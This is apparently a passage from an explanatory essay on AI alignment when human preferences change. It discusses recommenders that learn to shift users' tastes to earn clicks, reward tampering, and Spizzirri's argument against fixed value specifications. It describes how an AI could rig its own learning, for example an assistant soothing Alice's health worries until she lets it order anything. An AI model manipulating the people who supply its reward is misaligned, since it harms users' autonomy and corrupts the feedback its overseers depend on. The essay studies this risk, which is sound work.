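Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies for reward tampering don't apply here, because the recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, and leaves its reward function, which counts clicks, unchanged. Direct learning and counterfactual methods also require that the true preferences don't otherwise affect what happens in the world, but a user's opinions affect every click. Scoring articles by a fixed model of the user's tastes would remove the incentive to change the user, but it would also ignore any new interest the user develops independently.

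Both studies show that ordinary training finds manipulative strategies when they exist and earn high reward. The researchers built that condition into their simulations, so the results don't show how often it holds on real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose simple Q-learning because it is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, but the larger systems companies use may not find it. Williams and colleagues later experimented with language models, but the conversations were too short to show a lasting change in anyone's preferences. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

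### Acceptable without being optimal

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard of optimal behaviour exists when people's preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other without such a standard. A teacher changes what pupils care about, and most of us can tell good teaching from indoctrination in ordinary cases. An AI system might likewise behave acceptably without maximising the right quantity.

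The recommender with the changed objective is a modest example. Its designers combined initial, current and undisturbed tastes so that a serious failure under any of them would count against the recommender, and they didn't claim that any one was the correct standard. ParetoUD is a stricter version of the same idea. Where it permits only inaction, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

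People could also state how they want to change. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Her first request is partly a preference about which of her future preferences should count. The dynamic-reward model can't express such preferences directly, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Even if it could, Alice's later request may also be a preference about which of her preferences should count, so the two requests might still conflict.

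Settling for acceptable behaviour makes the designer's task easier, but somebody still has to judge what is acceptable. Bob will approve if he judges after the agent has influenced him, but if only his original self may judge, he can never learn anything that his original self would have rejected. The designer can avoid the hardest cases by staying well within what nearly everyone would accept, unless the system's main purpose is to change people, as with therapy chatbots and educational assistants.

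### No single reward function to learn

A more radical response is that searching for one true reward function is a mistake. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They describe two ways to find such a function, if it exists. One is to correct for all the biases in what people say and do, which is impossible without assumptions that can't be inferred from that behaviour. The other is to get feedback from people in an ideal, fully informed and impartial state of mind, which nobody can reach. Designers will therefore have to work with reward functions that at least appear to change.

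Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that optimising any fixed representation of human values is insufficient for robust alignment. He includes inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, and combines three arguments:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Someone who picks one option over another may be acting on a moral commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same.
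- Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function ranks every outcome on a single scale, so it must misrepresent them.
- A powerful system changes the world in which its designers described people's values, and the terms of the description change meaning. A user may "consent" to something only because the assistant has spent months building an emotional bond. Explicit approval and unmanipulated approval used to be close enough that nobody had to choose between them.

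Spizzirri's main claim is that the usual answers to these problems undermine each other. A designer might respond to conflicting values by keeping several objectives unranked, but each time the agent acts, it must rank them implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human to decide. More data won't supply the ranking if facts can't establish values, and the objectives may soon be out of date.

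The third argument is the most relevant to Bob and Alice, and it doesn't depend on the other two. The second is more open to dispute because Berlin's view is influential but not settled, and an assistant that delivers parcels or places blocks rarely has to weigh liberty against equality. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision. He also says he has proved only that the known solutions fail together, not that no fixed specification could ever work.

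Spizzirri attributes the problem to "closure", the point at which a specification stops being updated by the process it governs. An assistance game is closed even though the robot keeps learning, because the robot only refines its estimate of a utility function that the designer assumed from the start. He favours systems whose values continue to develop through interaction with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build them.

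Such systems would bring back the original risk of online reward learning. People could modify the learning process while it runs, which almost certainly makes the process riggable. If the agent also plans to score well by its future values, it has a reason to influence the people who revise them. For example, Alice's assistant could soothe her worries about her health until she told it to order whatever she liked.
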